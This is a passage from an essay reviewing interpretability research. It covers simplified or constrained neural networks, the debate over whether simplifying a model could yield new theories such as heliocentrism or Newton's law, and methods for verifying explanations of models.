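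Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced s with a constant, its average value. Doing this everywhere at once ruins a model, so they changed one place at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. They compared the results with models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. These are the losses on held-out web text:

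| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

Every model without LayerNorm had a lower loss than its original, but only because fine-tuning on this kind of text helps. Compared with fine-tuned models that kept LayerNorm, removing it raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.07, and longer training did not close the gap. Draye and colleagues compared their sparse-attention models with the original models. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on web text, so sparse attention may have raised its loss by more than the 0.02 they measured.

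After LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 Small, a common estimate of each attention head's direct contribution to the output became exact. In the original model, that estimate was off by 49% on average. Attribution patching, a shortcut for estimating the effect of swapping activations, did not become more accurate, although researchers had partly blamed LayerNorm for its errors.

### Compression judged by accuracy

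Engineers also prune finished models to save memory and computation. In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) pruned small networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they removed the neurons with the smallest weights, accuracy held up under slight compression but fell rapidly as they removed more.

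Kuniya and Ohkubo also merged similar neurons instead of deleting them. Averaging the weights of neurons, like averaging those of whole networks, doesn't average their outputs, so they fitted weights that bring the new neuron's output close to the average of the original neurons' outputs on many inputs. They found the original weights more useful for deciding which neurons to merge, and activations more useful for constructing the merged neuron.

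They judged the results mainly by accuracy on test images. This is the right measure for a digit recogniser that uses less compute, but it doesn't show whether the merged neurons had the same role or whether the network is now easier to understand. Pruning can help us understand a network if the goal is to learn what the remaining connections do, as in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues. But Drori's results show that good performance is not enough evidence for that purpose either.

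### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a way to simplify the description of a model without changing the model. They write its complete list of weights as a sum of parts,

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

and make three demands:

- **Faithful:** the parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** each input needs as few of the parts as possible.
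- **Simple:** each part contains as little machinery as possible.

The last demand rules out counting the whole network as a single part, and the second keeps us from making every weight its own part, which would teach us nothing about which weights work together.

Suppose a model contains the table [2 1; 1 2], where the semicolon separates the rows, and this table only ever multiplies the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can split it like this:

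[2 1; 1 2] = 1.5·[1 1; 1 1] + 0.5·[1 −1; −1 1]

For the input (1, 1), the first part gives (3, 3), which is the full answer, and the second gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the first part gives (0, 0) and the second gives the full answer, (1, −1). So each input needs only one part. Each part is also simple, because it is a single column times a single row. If we made each of the four weights its own part, both inputs would need all four. Standard matrix algebra could find this split too, but parameter decomposition allows more parts than the table has rows or columns, because a network may store more mechanisms than that.

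The first version of the method recovered the known mechanisms of a toy model, but its training was brittle and the parts it found tended to be too small. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method more practical by making each part a column times a row, and it trained a function to estimate which parts matter for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers.

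Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights, and made the test of importance stricter. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so under a lenient test, both would count as unimportant. But deleting only one changes the output by 5. The stricter test requires the model to still work when any combination of the unimportant parts is deleted, so both parts count as important. There are too many combinations to try, so the training uses some chosen at random and others chosen by a search to do as much damage as possible. A commenter on Drori's post suspects that pruned circuits rely on cancellations of this kind, and recommends the same remedy.

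The decomposition has about 10,000 active parts, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many of the parts respond to recognisable kinds of text. For example, two parts in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of parts.

| Parts in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
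| All the parts | 2.72 |
| The important parts, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 |
| Only the important parts | 2.94 |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it may look, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after only about 12% of its training. The decomposition also withstands a short search for damaging deletions much better than a long one. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but it isn't clear how much robustness is enough.

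Bushnaq and colleagues found that their method reproduced the model better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objective, although their method still did better when the test differed from the training. The model is also about half the size of GPT-2 Small, so the method has yet to be shown to work at the scale of the largest models.

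### Is the simpler model still the same model?

The central difficulty with forcing a model to be simpler is that it may then solve the task differently from an ordinary model. In a toy example from Draye and colleagues, two small transformers learned to add two-digit numbers. In the ordinary one, information about each digit spreads across all the positions. In the sparse one, trained with a penalty on attention, the first layer attends to the two digits it has to add, and the next layer checks for a carry only when one is needed. Both give the right sums. Studying the sparse transformer would show a sensible way to add, but not how the ordinary transformer does it.

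In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that a downside of weight sparsity is having to train a new model, which he accepts because the circuits are so clean. To address this downside, Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones with bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model and placed a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. One half of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. Training also rewards hybrids, which switch from one model to the other at a bridge partway through the calculation, for making nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

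They tested the bridges in two experiments. In the first, they found a unit in a sparse model that recorded which kind of quotation mark had opened a string. They changed its value from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second experiment, they changed a unit that recorded whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probabilities moved in the predicted direction, but less steeply.

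This shows that the sparse unit corresponds to information the dense model uses. It is weaker evidence that the two models compute this information in the same way. The dense model must represent the kind of quotation mark, because it closes strings correctly, and a bridge could learn to find that information even if the sparse model computes it differently. The hybrids are a stricter check, but they compare the layers' outputs, not how each layer computes them.

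The bracket circuit provides better evidence that findings from a sparse model can hold for dense ones. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they average over the text too. But unusually long lists might also confuse a model that counts brackets in some other way. One could test this by varying the text length and the number of brackets separately and checking whether the dense models' mistakes follow the average.

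A second reply, that the loss barely changes, isn't enough, as removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL shows. On The Pile, a broad collection of text, the original's average loss was 2.44, while the version without LayerNorm averaged 130. A very small number of passages caused the increase, and the model seems to have been extremely overconfident on them. When Baroni and colleagues left out passages with symbols that never occurred in the fine-tuning text, such as control characters, the original's loss was 2.37 and the simplified model's was 2.40. The simplified model therefore fails the **range** test as a stand-in for the original, although its loss on familiar text was only slightly higher than that of the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm.

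Researchers can also compare a model's mechanisms before and after simplifying it. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which help regulate how confident the model is in its predictions. Baroni and colleagues found the same three neurons in the original and in the version without LayerNorm. Replacing their activations with averages raised the original's loss but had no effect in the simplified version, which was also overconfident. Removing LayerNorm had stopped this mechanism from working, even though it raised the loss by only 0.025.

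However, this difference between the models supports an earlier hypothesis that confidence neurons in the original model act through LayerNorm, though ordinary fine-tuning also weakened them somewhat. We can therefore learn about a model by removing one component and checking which mechanisms fail, even if the result is a different model.

Comparing whole circuits is harder. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied dense transformers and ones with 75% of their weights at zero, all trained to choose the next step in short logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of the two kinds of model overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but largely because many heads had tied scores. If the same 50 heads tie for ten places in two models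 and a fixed rule always takes the first ten, the models will seem to share all ten. Breaking the ties at random greatly reduced the overlap. But low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, since two networks can store the same mechanism in different units.

Parameter decomposition has the best claim to describe the original model, because its parts add up to the original weights. But an explanation of a particular answer uses only the important parts, and the model predicts text noticeably worse with those parts alone. The objection therefore still applies to what the omitted parts contribute.

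Ordinary models may also need less simplifying than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that circuits made from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made from sparse-autoencoder features. If that holds widely, it weakens the case for training a different model just to get small circuits.

### Uses that don't depend on the original

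A constrained model can be useful even if it doesn't copy another model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. A language model wrote a description of what activates each neuron, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a dense model with the same number of neurons and 50% for guessing. The comparison with the dense model shows that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe because few are active at once, not because there are so many of them.

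Since the researchers know exactly which neurons produce each output, they can use the model to check other interpretability methods. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and compared the results with the real neurons. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's output vectors scored 0.71 and the autoencoder's 0.47. The sparse model does well on the **use** test because it helps researchers choose between tools for studying other models. But the ranking may not hold for dense models, where nobody knows the right answer.

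Parameter decomposition passes the use test in a different way. Bushnaq and colleagues used what they had learned about individual parts of their language model to edit its weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions. They present this only as a proof of concept, but the edit was based on an account of how the model works, which subtracting a task vector doesn't require.

There is less evidence on the **repetition** test. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, but all from the same random seed, so we can't tell from them whether another seed would produce the same neurons. They also distilled the sparse MLP into a dense one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, which helps explain why ordinary neurons are so hard to describe.

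## Could simplifying a model ever produce a new theory?

A simpler model can be easier to read without containing any new idea. A new theory usually brings in something the old description lacked. For example, Kepler's three laws describe orbits, and Newton explained those orbits using a force that appears nowhere in the laws. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel doubted that anyone could get from one kind of theory to another by simplifying a trained model.

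### The epicycle objection

Patel imagined people having deep learning in 1500, before modern astronomy. European astronomers at that time relied on Ptolemy's second-century system, which put the Earth at the centre. In it, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. Together, these motions explain why Mars, which usually drifts eastwards against the stars, turns back for about two months roughly every two years.

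His argument has four steps:

1. A network trained on the planets' observed positions would learn epicycles.
2. Simplifying the network would remove the epicycles that do least to reduce its error.
3. Putting the Sun at the centre did not make predictions more accurate at first, and it didn't reduce the number of epicycles either.
4. So a procedure that makes small changes, and judges each by its effect on the error, would never put the Sun at the centre.

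### Did Copernicus use more circles than Ptolemy?

Patel's claim about the number of circles is roughly right. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counted only the circles that determine the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets along the zodiac, and found that Copernicus needed 18 and Ptolemy 15. A complete count is difficult because Copernicus also added elaborate mechanisms for the slow drift of the equinoxes and for the inner planets' movements north and south.

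Patel also said that Ptolemy's system was more accurate because astronomers had spent centuries adding epicycles to it. Historians reject this story. AIP's *The Greatest Myth in the History of Astronomy* (2017), the abstract of a lecture by Gingerich, calls it a "long-standing mythology", and Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* calls it complete nonsense. According to Counterbalance, the two systems are so similar geometrically that they make essentially the same predictions. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* also describes how astronomers worked from tables computed from one theory or the other. A wrong prediction could therefore come from the numbers in a table rather than the arrangement of the circles.

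Patel's argument still holds after this correction, because it requires only that the new system was no more accurate than the old one. It is less clear what motivated Copernicus. Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, contrasts Thomas Kuhn, who thought that Ptolemaic astronomy was full of anomalies by then, with Gingerich, who considers those anomalies fictitious. One known motive was philosophical. Copernicus wanted every circular motion to be uniform, whereas Ptolemy had let some motions speed up and slow down, so that they looked steady only from a point away from the circle's centre, called the equant. Copernicus used extra small circles to get rid of the equant, so some of his system's complexity came from a constraint he had chosen himself.

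### One circle instead of five

The close match between the two systems also reveals a weakness in Patel's argument. Treat all the orbits as circles, and let s be the arrow from the Earth to the Sun and p the arrow from the Sun to a planet. Then

arrow from the Earth to the planet = s + p

Ptolemy's two circles add up in the same way. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, p traces the deferent and s traces the epicycle, and for Mercury and Venus it is the other way around. Ptolemy's system therefore contains the yearly motion s five times, once for each planet. With one more circle for the Sun, it needs eleven. A model that stores s only once needs six circles and makes the same predictions.

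The repetition is easy to miss because astronomers could measure a planet's direction but not its distance. They could enlarge or shrink both of a planet's circles together without changing any prediction. Mars's epicycle is about 0.66 times as large as its deferent, and Jupiter's is about 0.19 times as large. If we rescale each planet's circles so that the epicycle has a radius of 1, the deferent has a radius of about 1.5 for Mars and 5.2 for Jupiter. These are the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance.

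Pruning, which removes the least useful parts of a model, would not find this simplification, because deleting Mars's epicycle would put the planet's predicted direction off by up to 41 degrees. But a penalty on the number of different circles would favour sharing one circle among the planets. The error wouldn't rise along the way, since rescaling leaves every predicted direction unchanged. Patel's conclusion therefore holds for deletion but not for every kind of simplification.

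Sharing the circle still wouldn't show that the Earth moves. The astronomer Tycho Brahe's later model, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, uses the same s and p. Nielsen's partial reason for preferring Copernicus is that Newton later explained the planets, falling objects and the tides with a single theory. A network trained only on planetary positions has no data on tides or falling objects, so this advantage could not affect its loss.

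### Scaffolding and contradictions

Nielsen's first reply to Patel was that a complicated model may only be scaffolding. Researchers could keep asking for something simpler, such as "the 90/10 explanation", which presumably means one that keeps most of the accuracy with a small part of the complexity. This might force the model towards a much simpler account.

When Patel objected that small steps would not lead to a different kind of theory, Nielsen answered with the example of general relativity. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, implies that no influence can travel faster than light. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly, so if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at once, although light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to arrive. People could then use gravity to send signals faster than light and even into the past. According to Nielsen, this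 contradiction forced Einstein to look for a new theory of gravity, and he went through several ugly and mistaken versions before reaching the simple one.

This reply concedes much to Patel, because the pressure to change came from a conflict between two theories, not from the complexity of either. Nielsen's account of special relativity gives simplification a larger role. Henri Poincaré had most of the ideas before Einstein, but he still thought that some force squeezes moving objects. Einstein changed the concepts of space and time, which made the force unnecessary, and only then could he drop it.

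A contradiction also doesn't show which belief is wrong. Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers correctly inferred that there was another planet, Neptune. Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than the theory predicted, by 43 arcseconds per century, and astronomers again proposed another planet, but there was none. General relativity explained the difference. Nielsen pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which discrepancy came from an unseen planet and which from an error in Newton's theory.

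### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested what a network learns from orbits. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped moving.

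They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, the search for short formulas, to describe its predictions. The correct law is

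F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to this one. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler program, which predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had seen. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the task was feasible with the right information.

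The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that its force predictions follow no simple law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and if no short formula fits its predictions, a search for short formulas can return a different bad fit for each sample. The control can't rule this out, because the simpler program's predictions did follow a simple law.

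Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a network trained on Othello games to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. Training it to predict moves seems to have preserved what it needed for that task, but not the whole position.

These results support Patel's worry that a model can predict very well without the right theory. Nobody looked for epicycles, so the results don't show that a model would learn them. Even a model that has learned the right theory may not predict well. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, a few force values from simulated orbits without saying that they were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly. All three date from 2025, and newer models might do better.

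### Could an operation expose a contradiction?

Vafa and colleagues exposed an inconsistency inside one model by fine-tuning the transformer and extracting five formulas from it. Someone who didn't know Newton's law could notice that the formulas disagree. But the fine-tuning used correct forces as training data, which nobody had in 1500.

Einstein's problem was also different because it was a conflict between two successful theories. One could look for a similar conflict by training one network on planets and another on fast-moving particles, then comparing their predictions for a case that both should cover. However, the revealing case, such as a Sun that suddenly moves, would be outside both networks' training distributions, so a disagreement there might only reflect accidents of training. Special relativity and Newtonian gravity, by contrast, give definite predictions even for situations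 that nobody has observed.

It would be more promising to extract a formula from each network, test each formula on new data, and then work out whether both can be true. Averaging the networks' weights is not a substitute, because even two networks that encode the same theory can have a loss barrier between them, so the averaged network may perform worse than either.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* why the transformer had not learned the law of gravity. They found that three fairly simple changes affected what such a network learns.

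The first change was to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the best weighted sum of the numbers in a list accounted for only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, which makes it hard to compute distances precisely.

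Ordinary numbers caused a new problem. When the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up until simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network less sensitive to such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

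The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough in Newtonian mechanics if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + a·Δt²

Here a is the acceleration due to the Sun's gravity. Suppose a planet circles the Sun at a distance of 1, in units where a has a size of 1, and Δt is 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity changes the first coordinate by −1 × 0.2² = −0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

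A network with only two positions therefore needs gravity or something equivalent to predict the third. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to test what each network represented. These are the approximate R² values:

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
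|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the network with a long memory represented orbits much as Kepler did, while the one with a short memory represented something close to Newton's forces. This counts against Patel's assumption that a network would learn epicycles, but only for data like these. Liu and colleagues trained the networks on positions in space, with the Sun at the origin. Astronomers in 1500 had only the planets' directions as seen from a moving Earth, and a network trained on those might well learn epicycles.

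The experiment supports Patel on accuracy. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits better, so anyone who chose between the two networks by their error would have rejected the one that represents forces. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Someone without this knowledge could try every limit and look for the shortest one that works reasonably well. A network with one position should do much worse than a network with two, because a single position doesn't show which way the planet is moving. This search might lead to the right limit without knowledge of Newton's equations, but only if the researcher was willing to give up some accuracy for a shorter memory.

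The probe results are also weaker evidence than they seem. If we rearrange the equation above, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2·current position + previous position)/Δt²

This is a weighted sum of the network's inputs and output. A linear probe could therefore find the horizontal and vertical parts of the force in any network that predicts well and retains both positions, whatever steps it uses. The total strength of the force is not such a sum, so finding it is better evidence. A proper intervention test would be to change the activations that represent the force and check whether the predicted orbit bends as expected.

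Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. They also speculate that a network based on forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

### Recovering Newton's law

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extracted the law of gravity. They applied the graph-network method that had recovered force laws from simulated particles to 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. NASA's HORIZONS system supplied the bodies' positions at 30-minute intervals over 33 years, and the network trained on the first 30 years. HORIZONS calculates positions from orbits fitted to observations, so the data already depended on the known laws of gravity.

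The network learned one function for the force between any two bodies, along with a number vᵢ for each body:

acceleration of i = (sum of the forces on i)/vᵢ

The number vᵢ represents the body's mass, which the researchers didn't provide. Symbolic regression then tried more than 100 million formulas for the force. The formula that best balanced accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation, with a gravitational constant close to the real one.

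The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the error to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect others, such as Venus, which has no moons. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the planet's pull on other bodies.

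The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network did. Patel had pictured simplification as removing parts that contribute little to accuracy, but here a change to a different kind of model made it simpler and more accurate at once. However, the researchers had supplied much of the theory beforehand:

| Assumption | How they built it in |
|---|---|
| Force equals mass times acceleration (Newton's second law) | The network divides the total force on each body by one fixed number |
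| Forces are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) | It computes one force for each pair and reverses it for the other body |
| Forces act between pairs and add up | It sums the forces from all the other bodies |
| The laws are the same everywhere | Its inputs include only the positions of bodies relative to each other |
| No direction in space is special | They rotated the data at random throughout training |
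| Distances and forces vary enormously in size | They used logarithms of both |
| Laws are simple | The search rewards short formulas built from basic arithmetic |

These assumptions leave little to discover. If no direction is special, and the force depends only on the two masses and the arrow between the bodies, the force must point along that arrow. Only its strength, a function of m₁, m₂ and r, remains unknown. The network and the search found that the strength is proportional to m₁m₂/r², and they estimated the masses and the constant. This is an important part of Newton's theory, but the researchers supplied the concept of force and two of his laws of motion. Lemos and colleagues agree that the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

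A preference for short formulas could also make the search miss a new theory. By a rough calculation, general relativity changes the Sun's pull on Mercury by about one part in ten million. The network's average squared relative error was about 0.2%, or a typical error of about 4%, so it could not have revealed this difference. Even with a perfect network, the search would probably discard such a small extra term, although the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory couldn't explain in the precession of Mercury's orbit turned out to be evidence against it.

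### Constraints as a source of meaning

Lemos and colleagues' result may mostly reflect the constraints they built into their model. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, sees such constraints more favourably, arguing that a network can represent part of the world only if its design draws on a theory of that part.

Kieval uses "scientific representation" to mean a model that justifies conclusions about its target. Scientists usually give parts of a model a meaning, like the 0.77 in the equation for pupils' grades, but nobody does this for the weights of a general-purpose network. Its users can only reason that an output is true because the model produced it. One could call this representation too, but Kieval worries that the concept would then become almost trivial.

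He proposes that a constraint based on theory can supply some of the missing meaning indirectly, by limiting what the network may learn. His example is AlphaFold 2, whose design encourages distance estimates that obey the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 4 from a third, then the first and third can be at most 9 apart. Such a constraint gives scientists a reason to think that the network has learned real structure, though other evidence can overturn this, as AlphaFold 3's insensitivity to disruptive mutations shows.

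The study by Lemos and colleagues fits Kieval's account well. Because the network divides each total force by one number per body, we can interpret that number as a mass and check it. The orbital transformers fit the account less well, because the network given 100 past positions had less theory built into it but still represented the true shapes of the orbits almost perfectly. In that experiment, the limit on memory affected which real structure the network represented, but the network represented some real structure either way.

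On Kieval's account, a network also depends on the quality of the theory behind its constraints. In 1500, accepted theory would have supported the constraint that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. A network built on that principle would have learned circles upon circles, and its agreement with the theory would have seemed to count in its favour. To get beyond the theory, someone would have had to try a constraint that it gave them no reason to choose. This is why Nielsen and Patel both thought that science needs many research programmes with different starting assumptions. Researchers could similarly train networks under rival constraints, including some that current theory rejects, and test the resulting formulas on phenomena not used in training.

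## How can we check that an operation gave understanding?

Feeling that you understand a model, as people often do after simplifying one, is poor evidence that you do. Thompson distinguishes the two in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, citing the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that misunderstanding can be just as pleasant. Researchers have better evidence for each of the five tests, though some of the methods work only on very small networks so far.

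### Range: proving how accurate a model is

Testing a model on some inputs doesn't show what it does on the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of a model into proofs that it answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. Running the model on every input always gives such a proof, but this takes a huge amount of computation and requires no understanding. A **compact proof** uses an explanation of the model to avoid most of that computation.

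Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by the accuracy its proof guarantees and by the proof's length, measured by the arithmetic a computer has to do. A better explanation should give a shorter proof of the same accuracy, or a proof of the same length that guarantees higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading any explanation of a mechanism because it measures both accuracy and simplicity.

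In one study, 151 one-layer transformers were trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each model's single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number larger by three gets about 40 times as much.

This means the proof only has to check combinations of three numbers. With the input (12, 30, 55, 41), for example, a mixture of 12 and 30 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone, because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If the model is right about every input made from 55, a final 41 and at most one of the other two numbers, such as (12, 12, 55, 41) and (30, 30, 55, 41), it must also be right about the original input. Even shorter proofs check two numbers at a time and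 assume the worst case for the rest.

| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

Here is a small example of the trick in the last row. Suppose two parts of a model add y and −y to a score, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. If we know that both parts depend on the same y, we can add them before looking for the lowest value, and get 0.

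A low guarantee may come from a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence about the explanation, because these proofs are valid even if the explanation is wrong. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that small errors add up. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and the proof has to allow for the worst effect of whatever it leaves out. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error ε after layer l like this:

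εₗ ≤ K·εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the total error grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 over five layers. The real error may stay tiny, but nobody has a short proof that it does. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. When they approximated several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors.

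*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also tries to automate the proofs, which people have so far had to design for each task. It uses a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the proof gives a useful guarantee for one MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron. The researchers penalised this overlap while training the crosscoder, then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in a middle layer. This preserved 63% of the performance they got with all the features, compared with 10% without the penalty. Constraining a description can thus make proofs easier, though the method is not yet practical for large models.

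*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, though not necessarily on all inputs.

Proofs of accuracy also require someone to define the right answer for every input, which is easy for finding the largest of four numbers but not for summarising a book. These proofs reveal little about a model's mistakes, which matter to an auditor. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that circuits found by hand, and by most of the automated methods tested, keep much of a model's correct behaviour but don't adequately account for its errors. A simple check for models of any size is to collect inputs the original model gets wrong and see whether the simplified version makes the same mistakes.

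### Intervention: networks with a known mechanism

Interventions can test an explanation, but researchers also need to know whether their methods for finding mechanisms work. They can test these methods on a network that someone built to use a known mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a program that translates readable code into the weights of a transformer. The resulting networks are unusual because most of their weights are zero and each feature has a separate place in the activations.

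Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made 86 small transformers that look more like ordinary ones. They took most of the mechanisms from Tracr programs and trained new networks to follow the same steps. Suppose a program computes (x + y)·z by first adding x and y. For the input (1, 2, 4), it gives 12. For (5, 3, 2), the sum is 8. If we put that 8 into the first calculation, the result should be 8 × 4 = 32. The researchers assign the sum to a particular part of the network, replace that part's activations on the first input with those from the second, and train the network to output 32.

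This alone doesn't stop other parts of the network from affecting the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of parts with no assigned role and penalised the network if its answer changed. The trained networks passed both kinds of swap test on all their validation data. But when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the intended circuit had an effect. So even in these networks, we know the mechanism only approximately.

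Gupta and colleagues then compared five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat three of the others and was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth. A method that estimates the effects of interventions from gradients did poorly. The team argues that a method that fails on such small networks won't work on the largest ones either. But gradients in these networks are unusually small, perhaps because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them, so the gradient method's failure may be specific to this benchmark.

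Networks with known mechanisms can also reveal problems with the scores researchers use to choose between circuits. One standard score, faithfulness, measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) took ten circuits from InterpBench and four that other researchers had found in language models. They made many circuits of the same size by swapping some parts for others, and checked which gave the full model's answers on 100 new prompts.

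When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When the replacement signals were zeros, the figure reached 70% on one task. Among circuits that automated methods had found in language models, the worse one scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with signals from other prompts.

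Geng and colleagues blame the replacement signals, which give the remaining parts of a circuit inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices, but they had selected these cases, so the rate may not be typical. Their measure of a better circuit also relies on signals from other prompts, and it compares answers rather than mechanisms. Still, anyone who uses faithfulness should check that a result holds with more than one kind of replacement.

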